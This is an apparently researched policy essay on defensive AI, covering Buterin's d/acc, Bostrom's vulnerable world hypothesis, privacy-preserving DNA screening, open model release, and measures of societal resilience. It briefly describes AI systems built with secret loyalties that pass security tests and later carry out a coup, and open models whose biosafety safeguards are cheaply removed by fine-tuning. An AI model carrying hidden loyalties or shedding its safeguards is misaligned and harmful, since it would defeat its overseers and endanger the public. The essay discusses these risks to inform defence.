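Buterin accepts that the boundaries between categories can be unclear. He calls nuclear weapons offense-favoring, but nuclear power neutral between offense and defense and good for human flourishing, although both rely on the same physics. He also accepts that a technology can play different roles at different time horizons. He argues that other useful principles have the same problem. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom or whether the services they fund increase it, but nobody concludes that freedom is a useless idea. He sees unclear cases as a reason to understand the principle better.

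Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thinks the classification will be "very tricky." Many nuclear-armed countries have described their weapons as defensive, so an owner's description proves little. It is also difficult to classify technologies by whether people can kill or save lives with them. A group that has a vaccine can save lives by sharing it and cause deaths in another group by withholding it. The vaccine would then count as both offensive and defensive, but Nielsen finds it obvious that a vaccine is not offensive.

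Part of the answer is to compare each case with a world without the vaccine. If the people outside the group would have died anyway, withholding the vaccine is cruel but doesn't make it a weapon. If the group would never have dared to release the virus without protecting its own members, however, the vaccine has made an attack possible, though only someone who knew the group's plans could tell.

Nielsen suggests that it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology is in. This works well for deployments. For example, a bank's fraud filter might cut the bank's losses by freezing the accounts of thousands of honest customers. The filter looks defensive because it reduces fraud, but asking whose interest it is in shows that it helps the bank and harms those customers. Nielsen doesn't claim that the question always works. People who spread conspiracy theories often sincerely believe that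 they are helping their listeners, and claims dismissed as misinformation are sometimes accepted later. A government with nuclear weapons can also sincerely answer that deterrence is in everyone's interest.

Buterin is right that a principle can hold even if its edges are blurred, but someone who has to approve or reject a project needs more guidance than that. Grant committees often face hard cases, and in AI these are often in the middle of the field rather than at its edge. For example, the flaw-finding tool in the ten-flaw model helped attackers at one level of skill and defenders at another, and finding flaws is a central part of cybersecurity. Courts regularly decide hard cases about freedom, but they have statutes, precedents and appeals to help them. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that people want bright lines, which were easy to draw for nuclear weapons but are very hard to draw for AI.

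The blurry line between defense and offense matters more when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a funder backs ten projects, and eight are as defensive as they look. If each good project does 1 unit of good and each mistake does 1 unit of harm, the net benefit is 6 units. If one of the two mistakes instead does 50 units of harm because it helps somebody make a pathogen, the total is −43. Buterin's principle is therefore good enough to set the direction of a program whose mistakes are small and reversible. When funding a single wrong project could be catastrophic, the funder needs evidence about that particular project, and should probably refuse if the evidence is missing.

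Nielsen's deeper worry is "recipes for ruin," technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once people knew how. He thinks that if such recipes exist, ignorance is probably the only sensible protection. d/acc would still be a good start, but it has no method for avoiding their discovery.

### If powerful AI comes soon

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. Filtering the air in the world's buildings or replacing its insecure software might take decades. If AI that matches human abilities is three years away, and superintelligence another three, most of this work will come too late. Accelerating good technology would then not be enough, and governments would also have to slow dangerous technology. Buterin conceded that his first essay offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

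He said in the 2024 interview that nobody knows the date. He put some probability on powerful AI in five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred, so it made sense to do work that would be useful in each case. He gave no exact weights, but suppose the three dates are equally likely. An air-filter program that takes ten years would be ready in time in two cases out of three, while a tool for testing software updates that takes one year to build would be ready in all three. The filters would still be the better choice if, once finished, they were worth more than one and a half times as much as the tool. If the five-year date had a 90% probability, they would have to be worth more than ten times as much. Short timelines can therefore change which projects a funder should pay for first, though not which projects are defensive.

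The 2025 essay went further and proposed two ways to slow AI down. The milder one is legal liability, which would fall on the users of AI and perhaps on the companies that deploy or develop it. Buterin also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Liability would not cover militaries, though, which he considers the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

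If that proved too weak, Buterin would favor a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would keep every chip running, so no government could exempt its own. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps, because he expects laptops to do in about five years what only a supercomputer can do today. The pause would give people time to build defenses, which he thinks also answers the question of what the delay is for. This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up the hope that accelerating the right technologies would be enough.

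By November 2026, with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, Buterin was again considering that superintelligence might be less than three years away. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) claimed only medium confidence in his views but firmly opposed "Plan C," a response to short timelines that the blogger Scott Alexander had defended keeping open. Under Plan C, the most safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make a powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander has since replied that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

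Buterin uses a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for good and bad people, while an asymmetric one, such as logical debate, works better for people who are right. By this standard, a lead in AI looks symmetric because it gives power to whichever company holds it. An air filter is asymmetric because it protects people no matter who owns it. The distinction makes more precise the 2025 essay's call for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. It also rules out Bostrom's exception for responsible countries.

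EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes Buterin's alternative as a combination of distributed defenses, open access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access is the least obviously defensive of these, since the operator who attacked the print-management servers also relied on it.

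## Does a defense have to favor the many over the few?

A defense can work well and still leave people at the mercy of whoever runs it. A castle, for example, may keep raiders out but also give its lord power over the people inside. d/acc therefore also includes the favors-the-many criterion, which judges a technology by how widely it spreads protection and power. People disagree over how much power like the lord's should count against a defense, and whether some threats are so severe that only a powerful central authority can deal with them.

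### Mountains and castles

Buterin starts with geography. He credits Switzerland's survival to its mountains and to clever politics. The Swiss settle major questions by referendum, and many of them don't know who their president is. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where rough terrain helped whole societies stay independent of surrounding states. The open Eurasian steppe is his example of the opposite. He thinks the best places are those that traders can reach easily and armies can't, such as islands.

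Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest, because people who can't protect themselves have to accept a protector's terms.

Buterin's examples are suggestive but prove little, because he chose places that fit. North Korea is also mountainous and hard to invade, and its people are among the least free in the world. His own contrast between Switzerland and feudal castles helps explain the difference. Easy defense helps ordinary people stay free only if they don't need somebody's permission to use it. Mountains protect everyone who lives there and nobody can withdraw that protection, whereas the lord of a castle decides who may come inside and what they owe for it.

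### When the protector becomes the threat

Buterin explains the criterion by dropping one part of d/acc at a time. If people spread powerful technology widely but don't favor defense, they may avoid a dictatorship for a while. They still face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as their protector and staying in power permanently. If they favor defense but ignore decentralization, the central authority may itself be the source of danger. He uses Covid as an example because he thinks government-funded research may have started the pandemic, and that vaccine mandates and forced distancing caused a backlash that could last for decades. The first claim is disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a central authority's mistakes affect everyone at once.

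Defenses can also concentrate power without anyone intending it. A spam filter is about as harmless as a defense can be, yet Buterin observes that the need to block spam has concentrated email among a few large providers and made it very hard to start a new one. A reviewer who assessed each filter separately would have missed this effect.

AI could make a bad central government much worse. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away," about the practical limits on even a despot's power. An emperor couldn't watch everyone and had to rely on local officials, who might be lazy or merciful. Modern transport made distance less of a protection, and AI could let a ruler watch everyone. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar methods could let a political elite of 500 control a country. Police could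 let a protest go ahead, identify everyone from the footage and visit them quietly afterwards.

Someone who wants to seize a government today needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could make those helpers unnecessary. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A few insiders could also keep AI with superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves.

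No one has carried out such a coup, so this argument is about what could happen and doesn't measure how likely it is. It still matters for judging defensive AI, because a robot army might be excellent against invaders but also removes the people who could have disobeyed an illegal order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to check their systems for secret loyalties and share them with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. According to CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*, Buterin similarly argued in an essay of December 30, 2025 that spreading technology more widely can keep power in check without giving up progress.

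### The case for a strong center

Spreading a technology widely is a poor safeguard if any one of the people who receive it could use it to kill millions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

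His main illustration is "easy nukes." Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had taken only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, a ban on nuclear physics would have failed eventually, because secrets leak and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments couldn't have confiscated every window and battery either. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

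The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

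A few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If police stopped 99% of them, 80 would remain, and if police stopped 99.99%, about one would. The threat of punishment doesn't deter such people. Protective technology might stop them, but Bostrom warns that differential technological development is no solution where destruction keeps its advantage over the long run. Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are threats of this kind, and they are why he considers d/acc incomplete.

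Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon," everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be needed because a plague that killed billions could start in a single country that refused to watch its citizens.

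Waiting for clear evidence of danger might not work, because the monitoring system would take years to build, while a blogger could publish a lethal recipe at any time. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism." He doesn't say that the benefits would outweigh the dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He also considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

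The economist Robin Hanson (2018) was more skeptical in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, where he doubted that technology is making mass destruction easier and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Public distrust is another obstacle. In all nine of Buterin's Twitter polls, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolize it. But Nielsen points out that people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to dislike centralized solutions anyway.

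Garfinkel, in *The future of surveillance*, worries both about invasive surveillance that makes countries more authoritarian and about surveillance too weak to stop mass harm that is cheap to cause. The balance between these risks changes as technology does. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats vulnerability as a matter of degree: in 1900 the great powers could not have ended humanity, by 1960 they plausibly could at enormous expense, and bioengineering now plausibly lets much smaller groups cause world-changing destruction.

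When judging a particular project, it is more useful to ask how closely the threat it addresses fits the hypothesis than whether the hypothesis is true. Bostrom's argument for a strong central authority applies when one successful attack would be catastrophic, the ingredients are widely available and no protective technology is good enough. Fraud and most ransomware fall far short of these conditions. Engineered pandemics come closest to meeting them, but air filters and vaccines may still provide much of the protection.

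Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. Some, such as air filtration and outbreak monitoring, can easily pass the favors-the-many criterion. Another would stop people from buying their own DNA synthesis machines and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for them. This clearly fails the criterion but may still be right, so the criterion works better as a strong presumption than as an absolute rule. Buterin makes an exception too, since his emergency pause on AI chips would depend on three international bodies.

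### Five questions for a reviewer

Nobody can measure a project's effect on "power" directly, but a reviewer can usually find answers to these questions:

- Whom does it protect? A filter in a classroom protects everybody in the room. A bank's fraud filter may protect mainly the bank.
- Who operates it? Three operators who answer to the same minister are really one.
- Who can switch it off or turn it against its users? A hospital that depends on one company's AI to detect intruders is defenseless if the company cuts it off.
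- Can people leave? They need to be able to do so in practice. Anyone may give up email, but hardly anyone can afford to.
- Can outsiders inspect it? With AI, reading the code isn't enough, because a secret loyalty would be hidden in the trained model.

Bad answers to these questions don't necessarily make a project bad. Automatic software updates let one company change the programs on millions of computers overnight, and anyone who breaks into the company may be able to do the same. But they are also one of the best ways to reduce patch lag, which did so much damage in the ten-flaw model, and most people are safer with them. A reviewer could still ask the company to let customers delay updates and let outsiders inspect them.

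### Watching purchases for signs of an attack

Suppose an AI system checks orders of synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment for signs that somebody is assembling a pathogen. A buyer can split a suspicious order among five suppliers so that none of them notices anything odd. Combining the suppliers' records can therefore help catch such a buyer, but it also creates a detailed account of what thousands of scientists are working on.

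In a centralized design, suppliers send every order to a government agency with the customer's name attached, and the agency's AI searches them all. In a privacy-preserving design, suppliers encrypt the orders first. The system then uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data it can't read, to compare the orders with a list of dangerous sequences and purchase patterns. Nielsen mentions this technique for DNA screening as one of several promising ideas. If an order matches, several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see it or the buyer's name. Bostrom calls this kind of arrangement "structured transparency."

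| Question | Centralized design | Privacy-preserving design |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | The public, as long as the agency searches only for pathogens | The public, but only from threats on the list |
| Who operates it? | One agency | The suppliers and several independent bodies |
| Who can turn it against its users? | The agency, by changing what it searches for | The independent bodies, if enough of them agree |
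| Can people leave? | No | No |
| Can outsiders inspect it? | Only if the agency lets them | They can check the code and the record of approvals, but not the whole list |

Neither design lets people opt out, because attackers would be the first to do so. This is a drawback of monitoring, and a reviewer should expect better answers to the other questions to make up for it.

The design matters even if everyone involved is honest, because some innocent people will be flagged. Suppose a million people place orders in a year and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that flags 90% of the plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else will flag nine plotters and about a thousand innocent customers, or roughly 110 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom imagines the public accepting the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for each plotter, but only after easy nukes had destroyed a few great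 cities. The privacy-preserving design makes each false alarm less harmful, because an investigator sees one suspicious set of orders instead of everything the customer has ever bought. It doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

Requiring several approvals makes abuse harder, but it can also delay a justified search. Suppose each of three bodies has a 20% chance of approving an abusive search and a 95% chance of approving a justified one in time, and they decide independently. If all three must agree, 0.8% of abusive searches and about 86% of justified ones go ahead in time. If any two are enough, those figures rise to about 10% and 99%. The right rule depends on whether a missed attack or an abusive search would do more damage. These figures don't hold if one government appoints all three bodies, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

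An encrypted system could miss a danger that nobody had thought to put on the list, while a central AI with access to full records might detect it. Whoever edits the list also has a great deal of power, since they could add abortion pills or banned books. Changing the list should therefore require the same approvals as opening an order. Payments raise the same problem. ForkLog reports that Buterin likes Privacy Pools, which hides people's transactions while excluding hackers, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a hacker.

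Monitoring messages is harder to justify than monitoring DNA orders. There is no short list of phrases that only attackers use, so the AI has to interpret whole conversations, and a system that can recognize a terrorist plot in a chat can probably recognize a planned protest too.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that most current surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among groups with different motives, and often face no real competition. He finds this encouraging because these are obvious things to fix. He is also puzzled that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to do far less harm. The amount of data collected evidently doesn't determine the harm by itself. Nielsen's goal is "provably beneficial surveillance," which would suppress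 catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people's liberties through its design. In his 2026 essay, he concedes that nobody yet knows how to build this in general.

DNA screening is a narrower problem, and the privacy-preserving design is the better choice for it unless someone shows that the centralized one would catch many more attackers.

### Does open release put power in many hands?

Publishing a technology so that anyone can use it seems to be the simplest way to favor the many. Buterin says that Balvi, a fund for work on Covid and other airborne diseases, requires the projects it supports to be open source. If a vaccine's design is public, outsiders can check it and no company can withdraw it.

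Nielsen argues that technology gives control mainly to toolmakers, even when it is open source. In principle he can modify his web browser, but in practice he and nearly everyone else are stuck with what its developers provide. AI that writes software makes this argument weaker than it was in 2023. Nielsen expected such help to restore only some of the lost control, because even specifying what one wants takes great skill. Anyone may change an openly released tool, but doing so still takes skill, time and computing equipment.

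Attackers also get the tool. The operator who broke into print-management servers in August, for example, used an open-weight model. Built-in safeguards are a weak answer to this problem. The developers of Evo 2, an open AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that someone could quickly undo this by training the model further on those viruses. He also cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Developers also can't take a model back once people have copied it. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's 2002 warning that stopping a technology from spreading further is extremely hard once many people share it.

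Open release therefore does well on some of the five questions and badly on others. Many people can operate the model, outsiders can inspect it, and users can leave for another version. But nobody can switch it off everywhere, and whether it protects the many depends on what it does. An open design for an air filter protects people and gives attackers almost nothing. An open model that is good at designing viruses fails the criterion, which is about spreading protection as well as power, because it gives power to everyone who downloads it while most of the people it endangers have no defense. An open tool that finds software flaws is harder to judge, because the result depends largely on how quickly ordinary users install fixes.

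Developers can also release only part of a system. In the DNA case, they could publish the screening software and show the list of dangerous sequences only to auditors, since attackers could learn from a public list what to order and what to disguise.

Funders have an extra reason to support a project that can safely be released openly. Buterin notes that removing central points of control eliminates many of the usual ways to make money, and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. Investors have less reason to support an open air-quality monitor than one that locks in its customers, so a grant to the open project will often have a larger counterfactual effect.

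## When does an AI application make society more resilient?

Some attacks and accidents will get past every defense. How much harm they do depends on whether hospitals, power grids and governments keep working, and on how soon they recover if they don't. An AI application can help them keep working or recover even if it does nothing to stop an attacker. It can also make society less resilient by becoming one more system that people can't do without.

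### Resilience to what?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks or harm caused by general-purpose AI. For example, two-step logins help a hospital resist a ransomware attack, because a stolen password alone no longer lets an intruder in. Dividing the network into sections helps it absorb an attack, because staff can cut off the infected machines while the emergency room keeps working. Offline backups help it recover without paying a ransom. It adapts by reporting what happened and changing its systems so that the next attack does less damage.

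A simple formula for the hospital's expected loss in a year is *p* × *d* × *t*, where *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *d* is the share of the hospital's work that the attack stops, and *t* is how many days the disruption lasts. If *p* is 20%, *d* is 80% and *t* is 20 days, the hospital can expect to lose 3.2 days of work a year. Better logins reduce *p*, dividing the network into sections reduces *d*, and backups reduce *t*. Halving any one of them cuts the loss to 1.6 days, and halving all three cuts it to 0.4.

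The flaw-finding tools in the ten-flaw model affect only *p*. Backups don't change *p*, so someone who asked only whether break-ins had become harder would see no benefit from them.

Backup systems also work no matter who or what caused the disruption. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes how a faulty software update from the American company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines and police in Australia in July 2024, with losses of more than A$1 billion. There was no attacker, so the offense-defense balance was irrelevant, and CrowdStrike's software was itself a defense against hackers. A bank with a second system that didn't run the software could have kept serving customers. Similarly, an air filter removes a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist, so a reviewer can judge the filter without forecasting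 anyone's skill at making pathogens.

If the definition of resilience includes "resist," every tool that prevents break-ins also builds resilience, and the second test adds little to the first. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience only in terms of absorbing, adapting and recovering. That narrower definition is more useful for someone who has already checked whether a tool helps defenders.

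*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to some threat. For example, a city that replaces cash with phone payments becomes more resilient to bank robbery but less resilient to power cuts. An applicant's promise to make society "more resilient" therefore can't be checked until the applicant names a threat.

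### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Restricting an AI capability does little good once everybody has it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect capabilities to become this widespread more often as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore consider what society can do without changing which capabilities exist or who has them, which they call adaptation. The term comes from climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and building a sea wall is adaptation.

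"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation covers the last three links. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to particular people) and sends them to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government.

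- **Avoid.** The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, and governments can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal.
- **Defend.** Training and automatic warnings make employees less likely to fall for the emails. The company can also limit who may open the designs and require a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy.** The company can keep some false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer doesn't know which to trust. Governments can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the buyer, since stolen documents are often of little use without their know-how.

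"Defend" is narrower here than "defensive use," which can cover all three. A funder can use the scheme to see where an application would act and what is already in place there. A tenth email filter would probably help the arms manufacturer less than a first plan for responding to a successful theft. The scheme also shows that the best measure may not involve AI, as with the false designs.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for society's capacity to keep adapting, which means continually identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Under this definition, a warehouse of spare generators would not count for much by itself, although it clearly helps a country absorb a power cut. But the definition includes acting on known risks, which a list of equipment leaves out. People understood the dangers of smoking for decades before governments did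 much about them, and AI is changing much faster than cigarettes did.

### Measuring a country's resilience

Developers usually test what a model can do, which says little about how much harm it would cause in a particular country. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) to fill this gap. It sorts measurable indicators into three groups:

| | Biological and chemical attacks | Cyberattacks |
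|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality | Share of people online, frequency of attacks |
| Coping capacity: the means to respond and recover right after a shock | Stockpiles of medicine, trained responders | Security specialists, share of users who install patches |
| Adaptive capacity: longer-term measures that reduce the risk | Screening of DNA orders, AI outbreak detection | Security standards, training of future specialists |

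Some scholars add a "transformative" capacity for fundamental changes to a system. SCAF treats this as part of adaptive capacity, where it also places most of its examples of defensive AI.

Choosing an indicator means deciding which quality matters, such as the ability to treat many patients at once, and then finding a measurable proxy for it, such as hospital beds. Both steps involve compromises. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if nobody responded, which would have separated it from coping capacity, but rejected this definition because such harm would be hard to measure. As a result, hospital beds count as a measure of vulnerability even though hospitals use them to cope. Some of the proxies are also weak. The number of software developers with GitHub accounts represents a country's supply of security professionals, although many of those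 developers know little about security. Gandhi and colleagues describe their selection of indicators as only indicative.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data, with mixed results. Australia ranked second for disease surveillance in the Global Health Security Index but fifteenth for medical supply chains, including stockpiles. It did not require companies to screen DNA orders. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of about 20% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. They listed patch adoption as an indicator but gave no figure for Australia, which is unfortunate because the results of the ten-flaw model depended heavily on it.

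The main difficulty for Gandhi and colleagues was that they had no definition of "resilient enough" and no comparable assessments of other countries, so they didn't attempt an overall score. For example, Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6, but nobody knows how many beds an AI-assisted biological attack would require. Rankings are a poor substitute for a baseline, because the best-prepared country may still be badly prepared. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before a pandemic in which it had far more deaths per person than Australia.

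SCAF is more useful for finding gaps than for grading countries. On these figures, a tool that screens DNA orders would probably do more for Australia than another disease-surveillance system, since surveillance is already one of the country's strengths. The surveillance system might do more in a country with few laboratories and no DNA manufacturers.

### Measuring a company's contribution

In August 2026 Simons and colleagues adapted SCAF, which describes the society into which a company releases AI, to describe what the company does to that society. They focused on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, and drew up 16 indicators. Most came from risk-management recommendations by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley.

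| Capacity | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely the company deploys agents; how much they may do without approval; whether it presents them as workers; which uses it forbids |
| Coping | Ways to halt an agent; logs of its behavior; human review of risky decisions; repair of errors or compensation for them |
| Adaptive | A verified identity for each agent; public reporting of incidents; rewards for finding problems; risk thresholds; testing before release; attempts by outsiders to make agents misbehave |
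| Transformative (part of adaptive) | Defensive AI tools that help others; tools that let customers control agents |

Simons and colleagues illustrated the indicators by applying them to Microsoft. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 excerpts. Coverage was best for resilience measures that also help sell products, such as agent identities, testing and security software. It was weaker for commitments that could cost Microsoft money, such as fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, emergency shutdown, public incident reports and help for people whom an agent has harmed. The documents also describe a path from AI assistants to autonomous "digital workers," which Simons and colleagues count as adding to society's vulnerability.

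Their results show that counting mentions would be misleading. Risk thresholds had the most matches, 25, but Microsoft had not ruled out releasing models in its highest risk category with further review and safeguards. Error remediation had 15, among the highest totals, but "remediation" generally meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating a victim. The findings also depend on judgment. Simons and colleagues write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but their table lists automated containment of security incidents and checks that stop an agent's risky actions.

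Public documents can't show whether Microsoft does what it describes, or what it does but doesn't publish. Simons and colleagues acknowledge this, but they assume that an undisclosed measure is less likely to exist than a disclosed one. That is plausible for a company that publishes as much as Microsoft, but less so for one that publishes little. No one has yet tested whether independent readers would code the same passages the same way, or whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer accidents. If funders or regulators rewarded high scores, companies could raise theirs by writing more documents.

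The indicators are more useful as questions to ask the maker of a particular application. For example, a hospital buying an AI agent can ask the vendor to stop the agent mid-task and measure how long that takes.

### An AI outbreak-detection service

An AI service might read wastewater tests, pharmacy sales and clinic notes, and alert a health department when a disease seems to be spreading. SCAF lists AI monitoring of this kind as a transformative capacity, but the service is harder to judge against all three capacities than that listing suggests.

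The clearest benefit is to coping capacity. If cases double every four days and the service raises the alarm 12 days earlier than doctors would have, officials can start to respond when there are 100 cases instead of 800. They lose this advantage if they wait for doctors to confirm the alert, and they gain less from it if they have no tests or medicine to send. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

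Officials will wait for confirmation if they don't trust an outbreak service's warnings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An outbreak service that checks 200 districts every day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them would raise 73 false alarms a year, probably many more than there are real outbreaks.

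The service can add to adaptive capacity if planners use its records to decide where to keep medicine or which towns need better laboratories, but installing it is not enough. SCAF can overestimate this contribution because some of its indicators measure whether a country has adopted an AI tool, not what the tool has improved.

An AI application may make society more vulnerable if it replaces an older safeguard, even when it performs better on average. Suppose that doctors' reports catch 70% of outbreaks early and an AI service catches 90%. If the two miss outbreaks independently, together they catch 97%. The health department then stops collecting doctors' reports to save money, and the figure falls to 90%, or 85.5% if the service is out of order 5% of the time. Both figures are still better than the original 70%, but during an outage no outbreaks are caught early, whereas doctors' reports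 would have caught 70% of them.

The timing of a natural outbreak doesn't depend on whether the AI service is working, but someone planning an attack might wait for an outage or cause one by hacking the service. Buying the service could therefore make the country more resilient to influenza and less resilient to bioterrorism. A funder could avoid most of this problem by paying for the service only if the department keeps collecting doctors' reports and practices working from them with the AI switched off.

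### Objections to resilience as a test

UK searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The term is loose enough to describe almost any product, and the more than 50 experts who gave their views for the article could not entirely agree on its meaning. People who manage backups took it to mean restoring what an AI agent had corrupted or deleted, while a governance team took it to mean having proof for regulators.

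Simons and colleagues also worry that "resilience" can be an empty buzzword, so they keep to the meaning that social scientists use. A funder can be stricter and ask each applicant which threat the project addresses, which service people would otherwise lose, and how much sooner the project would restore it. These questions would remove most of the vagueness but would also exclude some worthwhile projects whose benefits are hard to specify, such as better civic education.

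A more serious complaint is that talk of resilience shifts responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who live with it. It can make the harm sound inevitable and imply that people have a duty to cope with it. Simons and colleagues found some of this shift at Microsoft, whose guidance left much of the work of safe deployment to customers. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Resilience in the AI era takes two forms* (2026), a contributor from Oxford warns that too much coping can erode people's moral clarity and willingness to act.

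This objection is about who bears the burden, and it applies to some measures more than others. A course that teaches pensioners to recognize AI-generated voices and a rule that makes banks refund fraud victims both build resilience to scams. The course leaves pensioners to spot the scams and bear any losses, while the rule gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. Most technology experts surveyed for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) wanted institutions to take the lead. Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, and that liability and insurance can change how that cost is shared.

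Resilience might also become an excuse for taking more risks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that an AI system with some offensive cyber abilities might be a lower-priority risk in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. If better backups halve the damage from each attack, and a developer responds by releasing a model that doubles the number of attacks, the public is no safer despite having paid for the backups.

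Gandhi and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion for countries with low resilience, where developers might need stronger safeguards. That is fair, but models and attacks cross borders easily. The operator who attacked print-management servers in August reached 48 countries. A developer who releases a model worldwide should therefore judge it by its effects on the countries least able to cope, and should count only protections that already work.

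Some supporters want resilience to replace certain restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out the drawbacks of restrictions such as limits on which models companies may release, and discusses ways to build resilience without them. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, describes the contrast as one big intervention against many little ones. The little ones seem enough for fraud, where victims can get their money back, but they are much weaker against an engineered pandemic, because deaths can't be reversed. Bernardi and colleagues take the more cautious position that adaptation should complement controls on AI capabilities.

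### How much evidence is there?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defenses against AI risks and argues that it should become central. The resilience spending that Bengio and colleagues could identify was small compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024, though the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. Any one company or agency has little reason to pay for resilience because the benefits are spread across society.

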